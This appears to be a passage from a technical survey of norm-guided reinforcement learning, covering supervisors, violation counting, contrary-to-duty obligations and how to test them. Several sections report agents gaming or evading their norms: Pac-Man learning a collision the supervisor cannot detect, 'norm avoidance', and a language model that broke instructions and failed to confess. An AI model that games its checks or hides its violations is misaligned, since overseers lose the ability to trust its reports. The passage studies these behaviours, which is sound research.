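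In the norm sets in the last two rows of the table, by contrast, a violation brings a permission instead of a new duty. The designers intended this loosening, which a rejecting sink causes by accident. When the first violation ended the ban, Pac-Man broke the ban in 55 of the 1,000 games and then ate another 42 ghosts, almost as many as it ate in total under the plain ban. An agent that loses its guidance after a violation can therefore do much more harm, even in a game where violations are rare.

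Neufeld and colleagues also thought that the extra rewards had drawn Pac-Man into more deadlocks, because it committed 55 first violations with those rewards and ate 43 ghosts under the plain ban. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Deadlocks the agent could have avoided

The supervisor evaluates each action using only the present facts, so it cannot steer the agent away from a deadlock several steps ahead. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose planned route runs into a private road. If the street leading there is one-way, the car can only trespass or reverse illegally. The supervisor would not have stopped the car from turning into that street, because the turn was legal.

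As a result, the supervisor can enforce the merchant's secondary obligation more reliably than its primary one. Suppose one branch of a fork leads through three safe squares to an unavoidable ambush, and the other branch is safe but has fewer resources. Neither turn breaks a norm, so the merchant takes the richer branch. It then walks into an ambush it should have avoided and correctly hands over its goods.

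A designer can add norms that forbid positions from which deadlocks arise. Neufeld and colleagues tried this with a Pac-Man that was allowed to eat orange ghosts but not blue ones. It ate one blue ghost in 100 trial games, and none after they added norms against entering risky squares. But a better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts in 1,000 games even without those norms, so the test provides little evidence about whether they help. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that designers will not always be able to write such norms, and that a mechanism for planning ahead would be better.

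The supervisor also recorded no violation when Pac-Man ate that one blue ghost. Pac-Man and the ghost had moved onto a power pellet at the same moment, and the ghost became scared just as they met. The supervisor could not tell from the facts beforehand that the move would break a norm, so there was no deadlock, and the duty to stand still would not have applied either. A secondary obligation applies only if the supervisor detects the violation, and the supervisor detects only violations it can derive from the rules and the current labels.

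The lack of foresight also affects how well the agent performs its task. The agent learns its Q-values without the norms, so it may choose poorly once the supervisor has removed its preferred action. In a much smaller maze with one ghost, Neufeld found that banning the agent from eating the ghost reduced its share of games won from 68.5% to 46.6%.

Pac-Man's win rate dropped even more, to 13.9%, under a norm that kept it away from the power pellets, although it can clear the maze without them. One reason was that its policy kept ranking the forbidden direction highest. When the supervisor removed that option, the next best action was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man stayed in place until a ghost caught it.

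The merchant faces a similar risk after it obeys its secondary obligation. An unconstrained merchant almost never gives up its cargo on the road, so it gets little practice at continuing without it, and its Q-values for those states may be unreliable. The merchant coped well on the published map, but in a larger environment a designer would want to include such states in training, even if the agent would reach them only because of the supervisor.

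### One violation, one point

The fallback counts violations regardless of how serious they are. Suppose unloading on the road also breaks two minor norms, against littering and blocking traffic. Unloading then leaves three obligations unmet and fighting leaves two, so the supervisor makes the merchant fight. Rule priorities do not help, because they apply only when two rules have directly opposite conclusions.

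In the Pac-Man version, a designer can make a norm count double by adding a second copy of it. Neufeld tested this with an extra rule against eating the blue ghost. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate 2 blue ghosts and 34 orange ones, compared with 23 and 20 under the plain ban. Both blue ghosts were in dead ends, where there was no orange ghost to eat instead. The later version counts unmet obligations instead of rules, so a plain copy has no effect and the designer has to give the second obligation a different name.

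The number of copies works as a weight, so the designer again has to choose numbers. This is easier than setting penalties because the numbers only have to rank the norms against each other and do not depend on the price of ore or the distance to the market.

This is possible because the norms always take precedence over the task. The drawback is that a supervisor cannot let an agent commit a small violation for a large benefit unless someone has written that exception into the rules. Neufeld and colleagues tried a norm that barred Pac-Man from regions of the maze that contained some of the food it needed to win. Pac-Man obeyed and lost all 1,000 games.

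### A debt the supervisor can record but not collect

The current labels do not show whether the merchant owes a fine for crossing the toll bridge, so the supervisor would need to record the debt. For the two norm sets in which a violation triggers a permission, Neufeld and colleagues had the supervisor store a fact such as "has eaten a blue ghost" and include it at every later step. A designer could store "owes a fine" in the same way and delete it when the merchant pays.

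With the rule "if the merchant owes a fine and is at the toll office, it ought to pay", the supervisor would remove every action except paying when both conditions hold. The merchant would then pay, however large the fine or distant the deadline. This is an advantage over a penalty, which discounting can make too weak.

But the supervisor would not send the merchant to the office. When the merchant is several squares away, no single step either pays the fine or fails to pay it, so the rule removes no actions. Dropping the condition about the office would not help, because the merchant would then violate the duty at every step, whichever way it went, and adding one violation to every action does not change their ranking. The logic also has no deadlines, and Neufeld lists obligations over time among the things the supervisor cannot handle.

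A planner could solve this problem by searching for a route that reaches the office before dusk. It would need a map and a model of what each action is likely to do, and it would have to plan at least as far ahead as the deadline. The supervisor needs only the current labels and the rules, so a designer can attach it to an agent whose environment nobody has modelled. The two could work together, with the planner choosing the route and the supervisor checking each step, but getting the fine paid would depend mostly on the planner.

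### The cost of a proof at every step

The supervisor has to finish its reasoning before the agent can act. In the Pac-Man tests, which ran on a laptop and rarely involved more than 50 rules, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most. The fallback took 46 milliseconds on average and up to 114. A car at 100 km/h travels about three metres in 114 milliseconds. The delay is longest in a deadlock, which is also when a contrary-to-duty obligation is most likely to matter. The later version, which the merchant needs, runs SPINdle once for every action at every step.

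Most of these runs repeat earlier ones, because the result depends only on the labels that appear in the rules. Neufeld (2024) therefore runs the prover, SPINdle, in advance for every action under every combination of those labels, and stores the number of violations in a table. Building the table for the merchant took 484 milliseconds. In a version of the method that uses the violation counts during learning, looking them up instead of calling SPINdle cut training time by about 99.5%.

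The table stores a count of violations, so it preserves the difference between fighting and unloading, which the 2022 algorithm for writing temporal-logic formulas lost. Like that algorithm, the table is practical only when the norms mention few labels.

### Several advisors, and agents that game the rules

The supervisor applies one fixed set of norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) proposes a design called π-NoCCHIO, in which several advisors supervise the agent. The advisors represent stakeholders, who may disagree, and they exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the present situation. A symbolic reasoning engine then decides which norms apply, and the agent learns to follow them.

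An argument that defeats a norm works like an exception, so no violation occurs to trigger a contrary-to-duty obligation. If the merchant's advisors agreed that the prohibition on danger does not apply on an unavoidable road, a duty triggered by breaking that prohibition would never arise there.

Alcaraz also describes norm avoidance, in which an agent games its norms, much as some agents find unintended ways to earn a reward. The tests of possible remedies distinguish cases where the agent itself creates the situation that defeats a norm from cases where something else does.

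An agent could game a secondary obligation in a similar way. The merchant's rules count unloading under attack as negotiating, however little it has to unload. If the merchant could hide its ore before reaching the bandits and fetch it afterwards, it would meet its duty and lose nothing. A merchant that learned its policy without norms has no reason to discover this trick, but it would have one if the supervisor's verdicts also served as a second reward during training, as in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022).

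## Learning from counted violations

An agent cannot plan around norms if it learns its task without them and encounters them only through the supervisor. In 2022, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* therefore moved the supervisor into training. At every step of norm-guided reinforcement learning (NGRL), the agent receives the ordinary task reward and a second reward, which is a fixed penalty, such as −1, if the supervisor finds that the action breaks a norm, and 0 otherwise.

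### A penalty whose size does not matter

The agent keeps a separate table of Q-values for each reward. An action's normative Q-value estimates the discounted penalties that will follow, and its task Q-value estimates the discounted task reward. The agent chooses an action in two steps:

1. Keep the actions with the highest normative Q-value.
2. From these, take the one with the highest task Q-value.

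Suppose one route brings a single violation now, and another brings one now and one at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the routes are worth −1 and −1.9 if the penalty is −1, and −100 and −190 if it is −100. The first route is better either way. The 2022 paper proves that multiplying the penalty by a positive number multiplies every policy's normative value by the same number, so the order of the policies stays the same. The agent never adds penalties to task rewards, so it doesn't matter that selling ore earns 100 points while the penalty for a violation is only 1.

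The paper also tested an agent that does add the two Q-values, after multiplying the normative one by a weight. If the weight is large enough, this agent also puts compliance first. But the designer has to find that weight, and doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the weight, so the size of the penalty matters again.

Both versions learned the same policy in a Pac-Man maze of 5 by 3 squares with one ghost, which Pac-Man ought not to eat. Training took 9,000 games, and the results below come from 1,000 test games.

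| Training | Supervisor at run time | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Task only | Yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

NGRL alone prevented about five-sixths of the violations. Adding the supervisor prevented nearly all the rest, so Pac-Man could have avoided the ghosts in those cases but had not learned to. With the supervisor, the NGRL agent also won far more games than an agent trained only on the task.

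The larger maze had too many states for a table, so the agent estimated its Q-values from a few features, such as the distance to the nearest food. With these estimates, the version that puts compliance first stayed in its starting position, where it could not break a norm. Lowering the method's threshold could help. At −0.01, for example, the agent treats all actions with a normative Q-value above −0.01 as equally compliant, so it can accept a small risk of a violation. The paper kept the threshold at 0. With any lower threshold, the size of the penalty would matter, because the two are in the same units.

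### Why the merchant still fights

When bandits attack the merchant on the dangerous road, every action breaks the prohibition on being in danger. The table uses the task values from the earlier examples and again counts dealing with the bandits and moving on as one step. Trying to escape always fails and so adds a second step in danger.

| Action | Norms broken | Penalty | Normative Q-value | Task Q-value |
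|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 2 | −1 | −1 | 90 |
| Unload | 1 | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| Try to escape | 2 | −1 | −1.9 | 81 |

The first step of the choice removes "try to escape". Fighting and unloading have the same normative Q-value, so the merchant chooses between them by task Q-value and fights. A larger penalty would not break the tie, because with a penalty of −1,000 both actions would have a normative Q-value of −1,000.

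Neufeld trained a merchant this way in 2024. It fought the bandits in the first dangerous area but took the safe path around the second, so NGRL enforced the primary obligation but not the secondary one. The run-time supervisor has trouble with the primary obligation instead.

The 2022 version also used the faster supervisor's narrow definition of violation. Neufeld replaced it with the later supervisor's definition, which counts every obligation that the agent does not provably meet. This wider definition detects more violations but does not break the tie. The merchant in the 2024 test was already using it and still fought.

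### Counting as a tie-breaker

To break the tie, Neufeld has the agent record how many violations each action involves. The penalty stays at −1 for any step with a violation, whether the agent breaks one norm or five. The count enters the choice as a new middle step:

1. Keep the actions with the highest normative Q-value.
2. From these, keep the ones with the fewest violations at the present step.
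3. From these, take the one with the highest task Q-value.

| Action | Normative Q-value | Violations now | Task Q-value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | −1 | 2 | 90 | Removed in step 2 |
| Unload | −1 | 1 | −10 | Chosen |
| Try to escape | −1.9 | 2 | 81 | Removed in step 1 |

The trained merchant now unloaded in the first area and still avoided the second. This is again one path on one deterministic map, but Neufeld ran the method there with and without counting, which shows what counting contributes. The NRB experiments did not compare runs with and without the reset.

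### One violation now or two later

The agent gives long-term penalties priority over present violations, so it can break a norm now to avoid breaking it more often later. Neufeld tested this on a map with four dangerous areas. After the first, the merchant could either enter the second and meet no bandits after that, or go around it and then have to pass through the other two. It entered the second area, and it unloaded its goods whenever it was attacked. A run-time supervisor would have kept it out of the second area and so led it into two more ambushes.

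Neufeld considers the merchant's choice ideal because it leads to fewer violations overall, but whether the merchant makes it depends on the distances. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the second area right away adds 1 to the discounted violation count. If the other two areas are 3 and 6 steps away, passing through them adds 0.73 + 0.53 = 1.26, so the merchant enters the second area. If they are 6 and 10 steps away, passing through them adds only 0.53 + 0.35 = 0.88, so the merchant goes around the second area and commits two violations instead of one.

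Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations when episodes are sure to end, so that distant but unavoidable violations keep their full weight. The merchant would then choose one violation over two, however far off the two are. This seems right for a traffic rule. But many people would deny that an agent may kill once now to avoid having to kill twice later, and an agent that adds up violations cannot represent that view.

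The agent's foresight could also help it repay a debt. The logic has no deadlines, but a designer could work around this with a label for "owes a fine" and a norm against owing one at dusk. A merchant in debt would then expect a penalty on every path that doesn't pass the toll office in time, so it would learn to go there and pay, however large the fine. Twenty steps before dusk, defaulting has a normative value of −0.9²⁰, or about −0.12, and paying has a value of 0, which settles the choice if no other violations are involved. An NRB needed a penalty of 165 to enforce a 20-point fine at the same distance. Neufeld did not test a norm of this kind.

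### When meeting the duty takes longer

Neufeld proves that the agent's policy minimises the "expected non-compliance count". Neufeld describes this as the expected number of violations, but the formula adds 1 for each step with at least one violation, however many norms the agent breaks. An agent that minimises this count prefers breaking five norms in one step to breaking one norm in each of two consecutive steps.

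This can lead the agent to violate a secondary obligation. Suppose unloading the goods takes two steps on the dangerous square and fighting takes one. Unloading then has a normative Q-value of −1.9, and fighting has −1. The agent discards unloading in step 1, before considering the count, so it fights. The tie-breaker protects the duty to unload only if unloading takes no longer than fighting.

In a deterministic game, the Q-values of two actions can converge to the same number, but in an environment with chance events, the agent's estimates will almost never be exactly equal, even when the true values are. The violation count will then rarely affect the choice unless the designer treats nearly equal values as ties.

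Another limitation is that the count covers only the present step. Suppose the merchant reaches a fork where each road leads to one ambush, at the same distance. The bandits on the left accept goods, while those on the right always force a fight. Both roads have the same normative Q-value, and taking either breaks no norm yet, so the merchant picks the more profitable one. If that is the road on the right, the merchant will later break both norms when it could have broken only one.

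Using the number of violations as the penalty solves the problem at the fork. Alcaraz does this in the simple version of π-NoCCHIO, which adds up −1 for every norm the agent violates. Fighting then brings −2 and unloading −1, and learning carries this difference back to the fork. It also helps with the slow handover, though only up to a point:

| Steps needed to hand over the goods | Unload | Fight (one step) | Choice |
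|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | Unloads |
| 2 | −1.9 | −2 | Unloads |
| 3 | −2.71 | −2 | Fights |

Neufeld considered graded penalties of this kind but was wary of them, because it can be hard to predict how penalties of different sizes will affect an agent's behaviour. This is a serious problem for an agent that adds penalties to task rewards, but less so for one that puts compliance first. Multiplying all the penalties by the same number still changes nothing, so the designer only has to think about their ratios. In the table, for example, making the penalty for fighting three times that for unloading would be enough to make the merchant unload even when the handover takes three steps.

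### What counts as one violation

A plain count gives every norm the same weight, which still ranks outcomes correctly when the only norms are a primary obligation and its secondary obligation. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) studies single decisions and defines the cost of each as the sum of the weights of the norms it violates. If the primary obligation has weight w₁ and the secondary obligation has weight w₂, the cost is 0 for meeting the primary obligation, w₁ for violating it but meeting the secondary one, and w₁ + w₂ for violating both. Any positive weights put these outcomes in the right order, because the sum contains no task reward that could outweigh them.

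With more norms, the designer has to choose the weights. In an example from Engesser and Ciabattoni, a car must move to the right when an emergency vehicle approaches, but must not do so if a cyclist is on that side. If both conditions hold, each option breaks one norm. The options tie if violations are only counted, so an NGRL agent would choose between them by task reward, even if that meant endangering the cyclist. Engesser and Ciabattoni give the duty to make way a weight of 1 and the prohibition a weight of 2, so the car stays where it is. It also stays if it cannot rule out a cyclist, because the method assumes the worst case consistent with the car's beliefs.

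Weights can also be part of the penalty during training. Alcaraz suggests penalising each violation by the weight of its norm, and points out that many minor violations can then outweigh one serious violation. To avoid this, a designer can instead give the agent a separate signal for each norm and rank the norms. Neufeld leaves weighted violations to future work, as well as cases where the task is important enough that the agent should pursue it despite a violation.

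The count also depends on how the designer divides duties into rules. Suppose a driver has caused a crash on a motorway and now has a duty to help. Stopping to help would break two traffic rules, one against parking on the carriageway and one against walking on it. Driving on would break only the duty to help, so an agent that minimises the count drives on. If the designer instead splits the same responsibility into separate duties to stop, to call an ambulance and to stay with the injured, driving on breaks three norms, and the agent stops.

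Each rule in defeasible deontic logic has a single conclusion, so a duty with three parts needs either three rules or a new term, such as "helps", with its own definition.

Breaking a norm that another norm overrides adds nothing to the violation count. The 2022 paper gives the example of a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. If the duty to hurry takes priority, the prover derives only that duty, so the parent commits no violation. This is reasonable when the emergency is outside the parent's control. But an agent that causes such a conflict also receives no penalty, so it has no reason to prevent the next one. The paper suggests a smaller penalty for conflicts of the agent's own making, but leaves identifying them to later research.

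### Verdicts computed in advance

A table of violation counts, which Neufeld calls a normative filter, replaces the prover. The agent consults it at every training step. If the count is above zero, the agent receives the penalty of −1, and the count itself breaks ties.

| Training episodes | With the prover | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 732.62 | 3.34 |
| 1,000 | 1,508.54 | 6.87 |
| 3,000 | 4,541.65 | 20.85 |

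The paper gives these times in milliseconds, but the unit is probably seconds. Otherwise, an entire episode with the prover would take about 1.5 milliseconds, while a single proof averaged 1.1 milliseconds in the Pac-Man tests. The saving is about 99.5% in either unit.

The filter also fixes a problem with an earlier version of violation counting, from Neufeld's 2023 dissertation. In that version, the agent built up its counts from zero during training, so an action it had never tried in a given state looked compliant. The filter has an entry for every combination of relevant labels and actions, so it gives the right count even in a state the agent has never visited.

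Normative Q-values still have this gap if they start at zero, since zero is the best value they can have. The agent then prefers an untried action to any action it knows will bring a penalty. This is most likely to happen in the rare states that follow a violation, where the agent has had little practice. The designer could reduce the risk by also using the filter at run time, to remove actions with more violations than necessary before the agent consults its Q-values. However, this would prevent the merchant from breaking a norm once to avoid breaking it twice.

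A learning agent may find gaps in the rules that a filter enforces. In another experiment from the dissertation, Neufeld had the supervisor remove forbidden actions during both training and testing in the small Pac-Man maze. Pac-Man still ate 0.138 ghosts per game, and the supervisor reported no violations. Pac-Man had learned to meet the ghost on the power pellet, a collision that the supervisor cannot predict. After Neufeld also banned Pac-Man from the pellet's square, it ate no ghosts and won 81.2% of its games.

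When the norms change, the designer can quickly rebuild a small filter like the merchant's, but has to retrain the agent from the beginning. A run-time supervisor can apply the new norms at the next step.

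## Testing conduct after a violation

An agent that has learned to obey a norm rarely breaks it, so its designer has few chances to see what it does afterwards. When Neufeld and colleagues trained PPO agents to play Pac-Man in 2026 with a ban on eating ghosts as the only norm, the agents ate 0.0048 ghosts per game, or about one every 200 games. A test of 1,000 games would show about five violations. An agent that misbehaves after 45% of its violations would still have about a 5% chance of behaving well after all five.

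The agent also gets little practice at acting after a violation. The DQN algorithm, for example, learns from a store of recent steps, which contains fewer violations as the agent improves. A shield can remove the practice altogether. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas trained agents in random grid worlds where they ought to stay off squares with coins, and a shield blocked every move that would have broken this obligation. Without the shield, the trained policies would have met the obligation with an average probability below 0.2, although the obligation required more than 0.75.

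### Forcing the violation

To test what an agent does after a violation, a designer has to make violations happen. The merchant game does this with a map that has no way around the first dangerous area. Every journey then includes a violation, but always in the same place.

A conflicting norm of higher priority gives more variety, because the agent can choose when to commit the violation. In the 2026 experiments, the duty to eat a ghost early in the game overrides the ban. PPO agents trained under all three Pac-Man norms ate 1.10 ghosts per game, about 230 times as many as under the ban alone. But the agent trains for this violation in almost every game, so its conduct afterwards may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves after breaking a norm by accident.

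The designer can also take a trained agent and start it in a state where it has already broken the norm. A technique from software testing is useful here. Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, looked for weak points in agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. Their method has four steps:

1. A search program plays the game by trial and error, backing up whenever Mario dies, until it finds a route to the goal.
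2. The program notes each "boundary state" on the route, meaning a position where Mario can still survive but one wrong action can make death certain.
3. To run a test, it replays the stored actions up to a boundary state and then hands control to the trained agent for 40 steps.
4. The agent fails the test if Mario dies within those steps.

Each test was run ten times because the outcome depends partly on chance. After 80,000 training episodes, the agent with the widest choice of moves failed about 38% of the tests at boundary states, and the one with the narrowest choice failed 10%.

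Tappler and colleagues deliberately left out positions from which death is certain, because the agent can only violate safety there. That makes sense for a single safety rule, but these are the positions to test for a contrary-to-duty obligation, because a merchant that cannot avoid an ambush can still choose between fighting and unloading. The replay method would work for such a test if the stored actions continued past the violation instead of stopping just before it.

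Replaying actions also keeps testers from forgetting to set the automaton's state, which is easy to do when placing an agent by hand. An agent with an NRB responds to that state as well as to its surroundings. If a tester puts the merchant beside the toll office but doesn't set the automaton to "owed", the merchant walks past, and the tester wrongly records a failure. Replaying an unpaid crossing puts both the merchant and the automaton in the right state.

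*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) objects that a suitable route may be hard to find and may not lead to every dangerous situation. Finding a route is less of a problem for secondary obligations, since a route to a violation does not have to complete the task. But the route may still miss some dangerous situations. For example, a merchant that pays the fine after one replayed crossing might still default if it owed the fine in another part of the map.

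An agent can also practice recovery by starting in a violating state. *Fulfilling Formal Specifications ASAP by Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a "recovery problem", in which an agent starts in an unacceptable state and learns to reach an acceptable one as soon as possible, while always satisfying a second specification. However, the training method ends any attempt that breaks the second specification, so the agent learns to recover from the initial violation but not from one it commits while recovering.

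### Pac-Man under three norms

The 2026 Pac-Man experiment produced far more violations than the merchant tests. The maze has 5 by 18 squares, 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. Scoring is the same as in the supervisor's Pac-Man tests, with a loss of 500 points if a ghost catches Pac-Man. Each power pellet scares both ghosts, so Pac-Man can eat at most four ghosts per game. The norms are the ban on eating ghosts, the higher-priority duty to eat one before the score reaches 100, and the duty to stop for a turn after eating one.

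Neufeld and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms. DQN uses a neural network to estimate Q-values, while PPO adjusts the policy directly in small steps. The networks received 83 features of the game, such as the ghosts' positions and the score, along with the current state of each norm's automaton. Training lasted 20 million steps and used the penalties from the search based on overall scores. The table gives averages over 20 policies for each algorithm, with 10,000 games per policy.

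| Average per game | DQN, no norms | DQN, three norms | PPO, no norms | PPO, three norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosts eaten | 3.71 | 0.86 | 3.64 | 1.10 |
| Reached 100 points without eating a ghost | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Failures to stop | 3.43 | 0.0 | 3.39 | 0.0032 |
| Games won | 84% | 77% | 85% | 90% |
| Score | 1,490 | 856 | 1,498 | 1,030 |

Both algorithms almost eliminated failures to stop. DQN did so with penalties that the search had selected using PPO, so the result does not seem to depend on tuning the penalties for each algorithm.

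At least 0.13 of the 1.10 ghosts that PPO agents ate per game had no justification, because the norm about eating a ghost early justifies at most one ghost per game and the agents broke that norm in about 3% of games. The duty to stop applies to the unjustified ghosts too, but the published totals do not separate them from the others.

Conflicting norms do not always produce the violations a tester needs. Neufeld and colleagues also trained agents under the two conflicting norms without the duty to stop. The DQN agents ate an average of 0.09 ghosts per game and reached 100 points without eating one in 41% of games, so in about half of their games they neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points. They won only 18% of games, so they may have been losing early, but an agent could also learn to avoid the conflict by keeping its score low.

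PPO agents under only the two conflicting norms would have been a better comparison for the duty to stop than agents with no norms. They ate 1.03 ghosts per game, nearly as many as the agents that also had the duty. Agents with no norms hunt ghosts for points and have more reason to keep moving. The published results don't include how often the agents under two norms stopped. These agents probably stopped rarely, because each stop loses a point, but a count would have isolated the effect of the duty.

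Pac-Man usually loses only one point by waiting a turn, and even the smallest penalty in the search was 50 times that. The results are therefore good evidence that deep reinforcement learning can teach a secondary duty that is immediate and loses few points, but the experiment didn't test a repair that loses many points or one that stays owed. Neufeld and colleagues also compared their agents with two planning-based methods, policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL, but only under norm sets with no secondary duty.

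Agents that learned from images were less successful. They used DQN and received two consecutive greyscale frames of the game together with the automaton states. Under the ban alone, they ate only 0.0009 ghosts per game. Under the duty to eat a ghost early, with no ban, they broke the norm in about 14% of games. Training did not produce good policies for the norm sets that contained a conflict, including the one with the duty to stop, so there is no evidence about how these agents handle secondary duties.

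The game supplied the labels that moved the automata, so even the image-based agents did not have to recognise violations themselves. Neufeld and colleagues warn that a system that learns its labels could miss violations or penalise an innocent agent. If such a system missed Pac-Man eating a ghost, the automaton would not register the duty to stop.

### Failures per violation

Neufeld and colleagues report that PPO agents broke the duty to stop in 0.08% of "all possible times". They appear to have divided the 0.0032 failures per game by four, the most ghosts Pac-Man can eat. But the duty applies only after Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, so it is more informative to divide by the average number of ghosts eaten per game, 1.0987, which gives a failure rate of 0.29%.

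Both figures are low, but the choice of denominator can matter a great deal. An agent might eat 0.0048 ghosts per game, like the PPO agents under the ban alone, and never stop afterwards. It would fail every time the secondary duty applies, but dividing its failures per game by four would give 0.12%, which looks almost as good as 0.08%, because it rarely breaks the ban.

An average over 20 policies can also hide a bad one. The PPO agents failed to stop about 640 times in 200,000 games. Every policy would be reliable if these failures were spread evenly, but if they all came from one policy that ate ghosts at the average rate, that policy would have failed after nearly 6% of the ghosts it ate. A designer usually deploys one policy, so results should be reported separately for each.

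The same issue arises in a test of language models. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report separately on whether its answer followed its instructions. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it had nothing to admit. The share of violations it failed to admit is therefore higher, and would be 8.8% if it misbehaved in half of the cases or 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

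Admitting a violation is also an easy duty in this setup, because confessing never lowers the reward for the main answer and an honest confession earns its own reward. As with Pac-Man's stop, a high compliance rate does not show what the model would do if making amends meant losing reward.

### Checking the obligation by logic

A designer who has a model of the environment can calculate what an agent will do after a violation instead of counting it in test runs. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do this with model checking, in which a program determines whether a formula is true of a system. Their formulas can include probabilities, such as "the drone avoids the playground with a probability of at least 0.75". The check has three steps:

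1. Compute the policy with the highest expected reward.
2. Remove every action that this policy does not choose, so that only chance determines what happens next.
3. Use the model checker Storm to determine whether the formula holds from a given state.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested a contrary-to-duty obligation on a drone that flies to a hospital in high winds. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. They put a high reward on a checkpoint, which gives the drone a duty to reach it at the next step with probability at least 0.7. If the drone slips north instead, it has a secondary duty to return to the start with probability at least 0.6, so that it can try again. They forced the drone to move north and then verified the secondary duty from there.

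Forcing the move matters because a statement like "if the drone slips north, it ought to return" is automatically true whenever the drone does not slip north. A check that covered only runs without a slip would therefore approve any secondary duty. Checking from the violating state avoids this, and it works equally well for a violation that happens once in a million flights. The method can handle fairly large models. Checking an obligation took 20 to 25 seconds on a model with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, although the contrary-to-duty test used only the small drone map.

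The meaning of the result depends on how the logic defines an obligation. In its basic version, an agent ought to ensure something if every action with the highest expected value guarantees it. In the version for whole policies, every optimal policy has to guarantee it. The agent's rewards determine which policies are optimal, so they determine its obligations. By this definition, the merchant on the dangerous road ought to fight if it has only the task rewards from the earlier example, and ought to unload if the designer adds a large enough penalty for fighting.

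A designer can therefore use the check to find out whether the penalties produce the intended conduct, but not whether the norms are right. For example, the toll-bridge penalties of 26 and 5, which the shortcut in the linear program allowed, would pass a check from the merchant's starting state but fail one from "owed".

The published checker needs care when applied to secondary obligations. The definition requires every optimal policy to guarantee the duty, but when several policies tie, the checker selects only one. If fighting and unloading were equally good, it could approve the duty to unload just because it had selected the policy that unloads. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge that a modified version could check every optimal policy.

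The checker also examines the optimal policy for the model, but a trained agent may have learned a worse one. Using the trained policy in the first step instead would test what the agent will do, as long as the model is accurate.

The model must also record any history that the duty depends on. In another test, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas considered letting the drone fly over the playground if it visited the checkpoint. The policy that visited the checkpoint had an expected value below 40, compared with nearly 120 for avoiding the playground. They explain that the policy could not change after the visit, because it depended only on the drone's position. A model of the toll bridge without the state "owed" would have the same problem, since the merchant could not act differently when in debt.

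### When a constraint can no longer be met

A related method uses logical constraints to find a policy, not just to check one. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) start with a policy that satisfies a constraint, such as having at least a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal without entering a hazard. Their algorithm goes through the states one at a time, considers only actions that keep the probability high enough, and switches to a new action if this increases the expected reward. They prove that, without random exploration, the algorithm ends with a policy that no single permitted switch can improve.

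Makarova and Abbas do not include contrary-to-duty obligations, and their constraint applies from the initial state. The algorithm permits every action in any state from which the agent can no longer satisfy the constraint. On one test map with six states, the best policy that satisfies the constraint above still enters the hazard in one run out of ten. Once the robot is there, reward alone determines what it does, so it would take a harmful action if that action earned the most reward.

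The algorithm could probably accommodate a secondary obligation. The designer would add a constraint for the states where the first constraint has failed, such as requiring the robot to leave the hazard within three steps with a probability of at least 0.9. The algorithm would then use this constraint to decide which actions to permit in those states. The designer could test the result by forcing the robot into the hazard and checking whether it satisfies the second constraint from there.

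### Compliance by cost of repair

Tests of secondary obligations need to measure how often the agent meets the secondary duty once it has broken the primary one, at different costs of repair. For each level of cost, the measure is

compliance rate = repairs made on time ÷ violations for which the repair has fallen due

The merchant game is well suited to this, because unloading costs more when the merchant is carrying more ore. Suppose each piece is worth 30 points to the merchant, and the penalty for not unloading during an attack is 100. A tester starts the merchant under attack 1,000 times with different amounts of ore and gets these invented results:

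| Pieces of ore | Cost of unloading | Trials | Times it unloads | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| 3 | 90 | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 4 | 120 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The overall rate is 96.9%, mostly because in many of the cases the merchant loses little reward by complying. The separate rates are more useful because they show two different problems. With four pieces of ore, even a perfectly trained merchant does better by fighting, because unloading loses more reward than the penalty does, so the designer has to raise the penalty. With three pieces, the penalty is already large enough, so the merchant probably needs more practice in that situation.

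A similar test in Pac-Man could require the agent to stop for one, five or twenty turns, or to stop while a dangerous ghost approaches. Sorting the PPO agents' 640 failures by how much reward the agent would have lost by stopping might also explain them. If most occurred when stopping would have let a ghost catch Pac-Man, the agents were avoiding a large loss. If they occurred at random, the agents had not fully learned the duty.

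The tester should report the compliance rate alongside the number of primary violations. A merchant that skips the toll every day and always pays the fine has a compliance rate of 100%, but it treats the norm as a fee. The tester should also report forced and voluntary violations separately. An agent usually chooses to break a norm when it has a lot to gain, and the repair may then reduce its reward by more or less than it would after a forced violation.

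The tester should count violations from the simulator's record, not from the monitor that guides the agent. Otherwise, the count will omit any violations the monitor misses. With the normative supervisor, for example, it would have omitted the violation involving the ghost that Pac-Man met on a power pellet.

Forcing violations keeps the number of trials manageable. If an agent meets its duty in 300 independent trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions is below 1%. An agent that eats 0.0048 ghosts per game would need about 62,500 ordinary games to produce 300 violations, and repair might be equally easy in most of them.
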